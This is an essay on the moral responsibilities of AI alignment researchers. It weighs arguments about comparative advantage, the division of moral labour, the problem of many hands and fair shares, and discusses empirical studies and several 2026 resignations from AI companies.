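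Outsiders often can't check the argument from comparative advantage, because it depends on how much good technical work the researcher would give up. The best estimate of that usually comes from the researcher, who has an interest in giving a high figure. The argument from standing is easier to check because anyone can see whether the public authorized a researcher to decide something. Suspicion about researchers' motives therefore weakens the first argument more than the second. It doesn't affect Casper's complaint about how companies use alignment research, which doesn't depend on the researchers' motives.

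### Green's answers to the engineers

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Ben Green (2018) replies to what data scientists often say when asked to take a political position on their work. Some say "I'm just an engineer", meaning that they make tools and other people decide how to use them. One computer scientist defended a facial-recognition project by saying that anything can be used for good or for bad. When critics objected to a paper that used neural networks to label crimes as gang-related, a senior author called it "basic research".

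Green replies, as Winner does, that designs shape society much as laws do. In the 1920s, American cities turned to traffic engineers to deal with the chaos cars had brought to their streets. The engineers assumed that efficient traffic was good for everyone, and timed the signals so cars could flow freely. They helped turn the streets into roads where pedestrians did not belong, without passing any law about whom the streets were for.

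Other data scientists admit that their tools affect people's lives, but say "Our job isn't to take political stances." Green answers that nobody can be neutral, because values already influence which problems scientists study and which data they use, and that trying to be neutral favours existing arrangements. For example, software that predicts where crimes will happen doesn't look for employers who withhold wages, because the police seldom pursue them, even though they take more than all other thieves combined. A data scientist who builds this software without asking what counts as crime has accepted the police's priorities.

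This is convincing about people who build police software. It is less convincing about people who don't campaign against it, because every choice of work leaves something else undone. A nurse treating patients also leaves policing as it is, and few people would say the nurse had endorsed it. The claim that neutrality preserves the status quo also fits AI badly, because AI is changing the status quo quickly. A researcher who ignores governance leaves the new arrangements to whoever is making them, which may worry conservatives as much as radicals.

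Green warns against placing too much responsibility on engineers. He thinks it would endanger democracy if "unelected and unaccountable technical experts" made core governance decisions out of public view. He thinks data scientists should answer for their research, but nobody should expect them to solve social problems alone or hold them fully responsible for how others use their tools.

That leaves little disagreement between Green and defenders of the argument from standing. They agree that engineers may not decide questions of misuse and legitimacy for everyone else. Green also says that engineers make political choices in their own work and should pay attention to them, but defenders who accept Winner's point have already conceded this.

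The remaining disagreement is mainly about what to do next. Green wants data scientists to judge their work by its effects on people's lives and to direct it towards social justice. A defender would prefer them to take instructions from a body with democratic authority. Suppose an elected government with a clear mandate orders crime-prediction software. A data scientist who follows Green might refuse the job as unjust, and refusing needs no mandate. A data scientist who took the job and secretly rewrote the software to suit their own idea of justice would be deciding for others, which also conflicts with Green's demand that people debate such values openly.

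### The problem of many hands

Most of the alignment researchers in this dispute accept that someone should prevent misuse and do not claim that technology is neutral, but they think prevention is somebody else's job. Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses what can go wrong with this view under the name "the problem of many hands". So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

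The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists it first among the four barriers to accountability that she described. The others are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

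Thompson thinks members of organisations get away with too many excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one person, it would also excuse each possible replacement, until nobody was responsible. Thompson therefore holds that people can be responsible for a result that would have happened without them. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely is responsible even without having foreseen the particular one. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were bad, and they are still responsible for which one they chose.

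An engineer who adapts a model for an interior minister planning a coup could offer all three excuses, and none would be good. The argument from comparative advantage is better because it cannot excuse everybody. Somebody always has the lowest opportunity cost, so a person who applies the argument properly will name who should do the work. It becomes an excuse when people use it without naming anyone. Engineers then point to policy specialists, the specialists point to legislators, and the legislators point back to the companies that understand the technology.

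Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible for how an organisation is set up. They would look for flaws in its structure and recommend changes, and everyone would know whom to blame if they failed. They would need to know the organisation well but stay independent of it, which is difficult because much of that knowledge comes from friendly insiders. An AI inspector who depends on a company's engineers for information has the same problem. On Thompson's approach, people have to establish and watch over a division of labour, rather than assume that somebody else has the job.

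*Excuses, excuses* (2025) applies these ideas to AI developers. The article argues that developers are central to the business and science of AI but that the market treats them as if they were not moral agents, which lets them avoid thinking about their own responsibilities. It calls this morally unjustifiable. It draws on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as trial lawyer, whose holders claim that the job permits what would otherwise be wrong. It also compares developers' statements in interviews with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum describe.

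The interviews show that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role, and despite its title, the article does not conclude that they are simply making excuses. But they lack a professional community that would examine their choices, and many of their workplaces make it hard to act on their views. If that is right, changing developers' working conditions will achieve more than telling them individually to be more conscientious.

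Tricia Griffin, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the same subject, argues in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* that legal responsibility should lie with companies or their chief executives, but that developers should still have to account for their own choices. An alignment researcher can likewise leave the regulation of police AI to a parliament and still owe people an explanation for building what they did.

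### What AI developers say about responsibility

The most detailed evidence on how AI engineers divide up responsibility comes from *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), which draws on interviews with 27 of them. They included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors, across four continents. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always saw preventing it as a job for someone outside their own team.

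Those who made general-purpose methods thought the danger arose later, when somebody applied them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client had the final responsibility. Even a technical lead much closer to the harm, at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers, was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Alignment researchers who develop general training methods work far from the users, where the harm is hardest to see.

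To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer's remarks "felt like statements of fact, not attempts to be exculpatory", though they look like evasion. Software engineers learn to split a system into modules so that nobody has to understand all of it, and the interviewees seem to have thought about responsibility in the same way. One said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. People who sincerely believe a task belongs to others are not evading it, though they may be mistaken.

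Some of the engineers did act on their concerns. One watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the software would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

The sample was small, all but one of the participants were men, and Widder and Nafus found some of them through personal contacts. Newer research is also mixed. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing one organisation in 2023. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) Data scientists there mostly ignored the forms meant to make them consider possible harms, and one said she would use them only if they were compulsory.

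The team then tested whether better stories would help. They used AI to write stories about surprising harms that each participant's own kind of system might cause. In one, maintenance software gives low priority to a lift that only a disabled employee uses. Among 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. So at least some of the original indifference must have come from practitioners not seeing how the subject applied to them. The experiment did not follow participants long enough to show whether they built anything differently.

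Students sometimes reason more as the critics describe. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) asked computer science students in Canada and the United States to explain their choices between jobs. The researchers classified the answers of 18 per cent as "moral disengagement", which is separating one's actions from one's moral standards to feel less guilty. A few students said the responsibility lay with managers or legislators. But the researchers had to infer motives from short written answers, and a student who hopes for a new law may be right that a law would work better.

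Other developers accept the responsibility. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), many respondents said they felt highly responsible for the ethical effects of what they built, though people tend to describe themselves favourably in surveys. One developer interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) first said that responsibility did not lie with any particular group, then said that only developers who knew the data could remove its biases.

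Experts assign responsibility for AI risks both to those who build AI and to those who govern it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible various groups were for dealing with 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, their typical rating for developers of general-purpose AI was "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most. These developers are mainly companies, so the ratings are weak evidence about an individual employee's duties.

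A general weakness of this kind of research is its reliance on interviews, which are a good way to learn what reasons people give but a poor way to learn whether those reasons explain what they do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found growing awareness of responsible AI alongside limited training and uneven support from employers. Of those studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

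### Experiments on avoiding blame

Economists have studied that question in the laboratory with small sums of money. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave people a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew their own payoffs but had to click a button to see the stranger's. Clicking was free, but many did not do it. When the payoffs were the same as in the first version, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

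The same team also had pairs of people make the decision together. The stranger got $1 only if both chose the selfish option, so either could have prevented it alone. About two-thirds chose the selfish option, compared with a quarter of those who decided by themselves. People seem to have found it easier to be selfish when someone else shared the responsibility, which is a two-person case of the problem of many hands.

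Economists usually explain delegation by comparative advantage, meaning that people hire agents who can do a job more efficiently. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) tested whether people also hire agents to avoid acting selfishly themselves. Participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or chose an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. Dividing a few dollars takes no special skill, so efficiency cannot explain the difference.

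Delegating also protects people from blame. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), one participant could split 20 points equally among four people, including themselves, or keep nine, give nine to a second participant and leave one each for the other two. The first participant could also let the second decide. The other two could pay to punish people for the outcome. They mostly punished whoever had made the unfair choice, so a first participant who delegated the decision escaped most of the punishment. Participants delegated much more often when punishment was possible.

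Blaming a machine may work less well. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports newer experiments in which people judged teams whose decisions had bad moral consequences. Participants held a person more responsible if the person's partner was an AI system than if it was another human.

None of this interview or laboratory evidence measures the motives of alignment researchers. The laboratory participants knew that the selfish option was selfish, and they had nothing more useful to do instead. An alignment researcher who leaves governance to others may be doing work that protects a great many people. The experiments do show that people, many of whom share fairly when the choice is plainly theirs, behave worse when they can avoid information or let someone else decide. This probably affects alignment researchers too, but nobody has measured how strongly.

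The experiments also suggest that it matters whom a researcher relies on. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company and leaves misuse questions to its chief executive has, like Bartling and Fischbacher's participants, passed the decision to someone who gains from the same choices as they do. If the researcher leaves those questions to a regulator with no stake in the company, it is much harder to argue that they are trying to get a selfish result without taking the blame.

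### Lack of power, and the attractions of governance work

Someone who says "that is not up to me" may be stating a fact. In *Responsible AI Practices*, a review of the academic literature, Ruster treats a lack of power to act and the belief that technology is neutral as separate obstacles. Griffin asked 37 of the 40 developers in her study whether they could halt a project or withdraw a component to investigate possible harm. Seventeen said they could, thirteen could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven could not halt anything. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

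Griffin writes that a developer who objects to an assignment can resign, do the work badly, claim that it is technically impossible, or become a whistleblower and probably lose their career. It would be unfair to accuse someone of evasion for not becoming a whistleblower. Even people who began by speaking up may stop. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that practitioners suffer "ethical fatigue" after repeated conflicts between their principles and their employers' incentives, and that some disengage or start to rationalise. An outsider may not be able to tell them from people who never cared.

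Lack of power is a weaker excuse for senior researchers at the leading AI companies. They are hard to replace, their employers listen to them, and at OpenAI any employee can propose a change to the rules its models follow. They can also do things that require no power over their employer, such as explaining their published results to a legislator.

Critics call technical work convenient, but governance has attractions too. A researcher who moves into it may meet ministers, appear on television and influence laws, and may no longer have to compete with stronger mathematicians. Ngo's warning that the AI safety community tends to seek power also applies, since "nobody else is doing this, so we must" is a convenient argument for anyone who wants more influence.

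Some governance work brings more status than other governance work. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists, many of whom saw ethics work inside companies as a chore and building systems as the "real work". The only woman on one engineering team once worked out how to complete the paperwork for releasing a product, including its ethics forms, and her colleagues left it to her from then on. Filling in such forms brings much less prestige than advising a prime minister, though either might do more good. A researcher who picks only the prestigious parts of governance deserves as much suspicion as one who avoids all of it.

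The public has a convenient argument too. If engineers are responsible for preventing misuse because they understand AI best, everyone else can stop worrying about it. Bridgman made this complaint about the demands on scientists after the war. Each side can find a self-serving motive in the other, so pointing to motives will not settle who should do what.

### Tests for evasion

Looking at what people do when their argument becomes inconvenient is more useful. Defenders of each of the four replies to the critics would sometimes have to give up something they want.

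| Argument | A case in which it becomes costly | What a consistent person would do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | AI takes over the experiments that the researcher used to run | Reconsider a move to governance, even at a lower salary |
| Standing | The researcher's employer invites them to write rules for every user | Press for outside authorization, and treat the rules as temporary until it comes |
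| Technocratic overreach | A minister who shares the researcher's views offers them private influence over a law | Ask to give the advice in public, where others can challenge it |
| Technical work is needed in any case | Regulators need a dull measuring tool more than the researcher's favourite project | Take seriously the case for building the tool |

A researcher who fails one of these tests is not necessarily lying. They may have family obligations or a visa that depends on their job, and someone who says so openly is not evading anything. It is suspicious when people apply a principle only if it suits them. Oppenheimer did this, if Teller's account of their conversation about Szilard's petition is right. A modern equivalent would be a company scientist who says engineers have no mandate to support a law and then testifies against it.

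Another test is whether the conclusion would change if the facts did. Defenders of the argument from comparative advantage should be able to say roughly how many people working on governance would be enough, and what they would do if the actual number were much lower. A researcher who has never looked for the figures resembles the participants who chose not to click the button. If someone learns that few people work on a question and gives the same answer with a new justification, the answer did not depend on staffing. The test applies to critics too. If they would still want researchers to move after hearing that governance had more qualified people than it could use, they are really objecting to the technical work.

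Relying on others is most reasonable when they are visibly doing the job. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. The one who worked on a medical system said the rules for such products were so strict that the team thought about ethics even less than it otherwise would. That may have been a sensible division of labour, because a regulator had set requirements. The same attitude is riskier where no regulator has authority. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined how organisations responded after AI systems caused harm, and found that large technology companies dealt seriously with harm to users when a regulator put pressure on them, but responded superficially or not at all when no regulation covered the harm.

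Another possible sign of evasion is using an argument against a large commitment to refuse a small one, as when a researcher cites the opportunity cost of a new career in Washington to turn down a two-hour call with a parliamentary clerk.

All these tests work better when people commit themselves in advance, because anyone can think of a principled reason afterwards. A researcher could tell colleagues which change in staffing, the law or their own productivity would persuade them to spend a month on governance. If that change happened and the researcher still didn't spend the month on governance, they would need to give those colleagues a better explanation than comparative advantage.

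## What researchers who stay with technical work still owe

A researcher may pass every test for evasion and be right that they do the most good in technical work. That settles which job they should take, but they may still owe other things, such as a few days a year helping a regulator or a public objection when their employer fights a law. Philosophers have argued about such duties mostly in connection with poverty, and much of what they say applies to AI.

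### The moral division of labour

The division-of-labour defence resembles a respected argument in political philosophy. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel describes a conflict that everyone faces. All lives matter equally from an impartial point of view, but each person also has family, friends and projects of their own. Nagel proposes giving institutions much of the impartial work. For example, citizens who have paid their taxes, which fund hospitals and schools, can spend the evening practising the piano with a clear conscience.

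In *The Division of Moral Labour* (2005), Samuel Scheffler finds a related idea in John Rawls's work. He suggests that different values suit different parts of life. Fairness in the distribution of income is mainly a matter for a society's central institutions, while loyalty and generosity guide how individuals treat one another. People can live by these personal values as long as institutions take care of justice.

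People still can't forget about the institutions under this arrangement, since somebody has to vote for the taxes and pay them. Rawls also thought that people have a duty to help create just institutions where none exist, at least if they don't have to sacrifice too much.

Suppose a child gets into trouble in the water at a beach with a lifeguard. A bather is free to keep reading, because the lifeguard is better trained and already running to help. If there is no lifeguard on duty, the bather has to help, and afterwards has a reason to ask the council to hire one.

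AI has some outside oversight, but not enough. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models but cannot guarantee that companies will act on what it finds. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, adds that outsiders cannot see the most advanced work, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Overseers therefore depend on researchers inside the companies to tell them about the work they cannot see.

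Some researchers have left problems to other people without checking whether anyone was working on them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told *New York* magazine that his work had at first felt much like any other mathematical research. According to 虎嗅网's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he had felt that he could leave the philosophical questions and strategic choices to others. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar admission three days after the interview appeared. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he recalls telling himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning.

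### Taking up the slack

Now suppose there is no lifeguard and two children are drowning. Two bathers could each save one child and suffer nothing worse than wet clothes. One walks away, but the other brings a child ashore and has time to go back for the second. Going back would be taking up the slack, which means doing part of other people's share of a duty because they are not doing it.

Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that helping others is a joint project in which nobody is required to do more than they would if everybody took part. Otherwise people who shirk can shift their burden onto people who don't. This limit is attractive for world poverty, where a generous minority might have to give away nearly everything because the majority gives so little. In the beach case, it implies that the rescuer has no duty to save the second child. Murphy recognises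 how bad that sounds, and suggests that what appals us is the character of someone who could stand and watch.

David Miller's view in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011) is easier to accept, because it concerns only what justice requires. He holds that the bather who walked away is responsible for leaving the second child in danger, and that the rescuer has already done their fair share. He grants that the rescuer has humanitarian reasons to go back, but denies that justice requires it or that others may force the rescuer to.

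Critics answer that the second child needs help just as badly as the first. Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), doesn't think unfairness between helpers can justify leaving someone to die. The rescuer has a good complaint, but it is against the bather who left. Zofia Stemplowska goes further in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016) and argues that doing the share others have left undone can be a duty of justice.

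The critics are clearly right about the beach, where going back takes a few minutes. Murphy's worry becomes serious when the slack never ends. But Cullity also limits what we owe, so a bather doesn't have to spend every free day patrolling an unguarded beach. We help people partly so that they can have friendships and projects, so it can hardly be wrong to have them ourselves.

Some invented figures show how the views differ for AI. Suppose legislators need 1,200 days of technical advice a year and 600 researchers could provide it, so a fair share is two days each. If only 100 take part, each would have to give 12 days to meet the whole need. If only five do, each would have to give 240, which is a full-time job. Murphy and Miller would set the duty at two days in every case. Cullity and Stemplowska could ask for 12, since 12 days is a small sacrifice to prevent a badly drafted law on police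 use of AI. A duty of 240 days would end a research career, and even Cullity's view might not require that much, but every view requires a researcher to give some days.

In practice nobody has assigned these shares, so a researcher's claim to have done their part is hard to check. Researchers also lack the authority to do some of what others leave undone. A bather may pull a child out of the water, but only the council may close the beach. Similarly, if a legislature fails to act, researchers may have to inform it more often or campaign harder, but they don't acquire its right to make rules for everyone.

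### Builders and bystanders

AI researchers help build the technology that needs governing, which makes them more than the bystanders discussed so far. Iris Marion Young's work suggests that this matters. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argues that people who take part in a process that produces injustice share a responsibility to change it, even if they have broken no rule. Her best-known example is clothing made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt isn't to blame in the way a factory owner who locks the fire exits is, but the shopper's purchases help keep the system going.

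Young contrasts this with the liability model, in which being responsible means being to blame for a harm that has already happened. In her own model, responsibility concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much a person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act.

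Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, apply Young's model to software engineers. They think the liability model makes engineers defensive and keeps the profession from learning from its mistakes. One of their examples is a program that moved an X-ray machine to various heights above a table. The programmer followed the specification, but a technician later chose "table-top height" and the machine crushed a patient. On Young's model, engineers have to ask not only who was at fault, but also why nobody expected the programmer to think about the patient and who could change that.

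AI researchers score high on most of Young's measures of responsibility. Many have high salaries and shares in their companies, and senior ones can influence what their employers release. They can also act together, as more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies did in a July letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

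Building AI therefore seems to give researchers a stronger duty than bystanders have, but how much stronger depends on what they build. Someone who helped dig the channel that made a current dangerous owes the children caught in it more than someone who arrived that morning. A fair-share limit does little to reduce the digger's duty, because it restricts how much people must do for others, and the digger helped put the children at risk. Researchers who make models more capable are closest to the digger's position. Alignment researchers can reply that they were working to reduce the danger, and often they were. But their work would also help a minister planning a coup, so they can't claim to have only reduced the danger.

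Martha Nussbaum pointed out a weakness in Young's model in her foreword to the book. If responsibility is always forward-looking, people who keep neglecting it never become guilty of anything. Nussbaum thought we should blame them at some point. The model is also vague about when a person has done enough, whereas Murphy's principle at least gives a number.

### Three researchers

Ines, Tomas and Ruth are invented researchers. Ines works on alignment at a university and spends several days a year answering regulators' questions, but she never campaigns. Tomas does similar research at an AI company and says governance is someone else's job. Meanwhile, his employer pays lobbyists to defeat a bill that would require tests of AI systems sold to the police. Ruth is one of the few people who can tell whether a result in AI monitoring is sound. A regulator wants to hire her, but most of her research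 would stop if she took the job.

| View | Ines | Tomas | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral division of labour | Does enough if the regulator is able to do its job | Owes more, because his employer is weakening the institutions he relies on | May stay if someone else can fill the post |
| Fair shares (Murphy, Miller) | Does enough | Owes his share | May stay if she does her share in other ways |
| Taking up the slack (Cullity, Stemplowska) | Owes more if few others help and the cost is small | Owes his share, and perhaps more | Depends on who would lose by her leaving research |
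| Shared responsibility (Young) | Should also work with other researchers | Should organise with colleagues to change the company's position | May stay, but should use her influence |

The views agree about Tomas. He leaves governance work to others while his company lobbies against the bill. He didn't choose the lobbying, and none of the views automatically requires him to resign over it. He could ask the company to explain its position to staff, object with colleagues, or say publicly that he disagrees. He should certainly not let the lobbyists cite his research as proof that the tests are unnecessary. If he thinks the bill is bad, he can say that too, but then he has joined the governance debate and should defend his position.

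Young wants people to act together, but they can do that without marching, so the disagreement about Ines is smaller than it looks. Ines could help other university researchers set up a shared rota for answering regulators, which would also reduce the slack. Regulators may trust her partly because she doesn't campaign, which is a fair reason for her to continue as she is.

Ruth's case is the hardest, and the duty to rescue gives her less guidance than one might expect. If moving would cost her only money, Cullity's argument could well require it. But her research might protect people too, in which case she is like a bather with children drowning on both sides of a pier, and she has to compare the marginal value of her work in each job. Short of moving, she could also spend six months with the regulator or train a junior colleague for the post.

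### The departures of 2026

Several people at leading AI companies faced versions of these choices in 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. In his resignation post he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing to build very powerful AI first because they believed no competitor would be as careful. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave.

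*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that the post drew 169 million views within days, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk and attributes it partly to Coxon and partly to company leaders who called for a slowdown. A single resignation can evidently inform a great many people, though most resignations won't.

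Coxon's case doesn't show that alignment researchers should leave. His job was to make models more capable, so little safety research stopped when he left. He also thought he was adding to the danger. If he was right, resigning was a way to stop contributing to harm, and no fair-share limit would have excused him from stopping.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI was different because he worked on safety, leading the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving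 its safety measures. Robinson had a strong reason to speak, because few outsiders could have judged the culture behind those reports, but his departure also meant that OpenAI lost someone who knew how to write them.

Joe Benton's choice is the closest to Ruth's. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August and planned to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He thinks engineers can build the technical means of controlling the pace of AI, but that political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together. At METR, he could help outsiders see what companies are doing and still use most of his technical skill. But METR cannot compel a company to do anything, so his move would still leave the regulator's post empty.

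On 8 October, Bengio published an appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, urging those who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and he doubts that governments will regulate in time. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that LawZero and similar groups lack "people like you".

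This is mostly an appeal to do technical work somewhere else. A researcher who moved from Anthropic to LawZero would no longer be helping a company race, but might do no more governance work than before. The move could therefore satisfy Bengio without satisfying the critics of narrow research, because they want different things.

### The case for staying

Two senior Anthropic employees replied to Coxon in public, and both largely agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that "Anthropic is trying its best", but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (quoted in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear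 of less responsible competitors. Those pressures explain what the companies do, but they would justify an employee's staying only if the employee made the outcome better.

Others have tried to show that employees do. One Anthropic employee has argued that only a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in certain ways. He is married to one of Anthropic's founders, so he has a large stake in the company's success, but he accepts that people at outside groups can have as much impact. Alexander (2026) gives a fuller argument in *Against SURA*. "SURA" is his name for the view that companies and employees should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the leading companies to be ones that care about alignment, so that they can stop together when they are close to superintelligence and use their lead to make it safe. That plan needs good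 alignment teams inside the companies, and those teams would be weaker if everyone worried about safety had resigned.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is much the same as an openly nationalist race, because each side thinks it is the good one and so should get there first. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. That seems like the right burden of proof. An alignment researcher might be able to meet it, but someone doing Coxon's old job would find it harder.

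Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, offers a simpler reason to stay. Many talented engineers want these jobs, so anyone who leaves will be replaced by someone equally able who doesn't care about existential risk. This is better than the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it, because it implies that the replacement would do the job worse. But it fits badly with the argument from comparative advantage. If a company can easily find someone just as good, the field loses little research when a researcher moves to governance. To use both arguments, a researcher has to claim that the replacement would be as skilled but choose less useful problems, which may be true in some teams.

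Halberstadt also claims that insiders have more influence, and advises them to announce in advance what would make them resign. Insiders can only use that influence if they speak up. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and decided to concentrate on making their own work as safe as they could. Speaking up has risks. Bot Mutiny mentions a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, and 虎嗅网 notes that companies may tie departing employees' shares to a promise not to criticise them. But Hubinger and Marks told the public what they believed about the danger while still working at Anthropic, without having to reveal company secrets.
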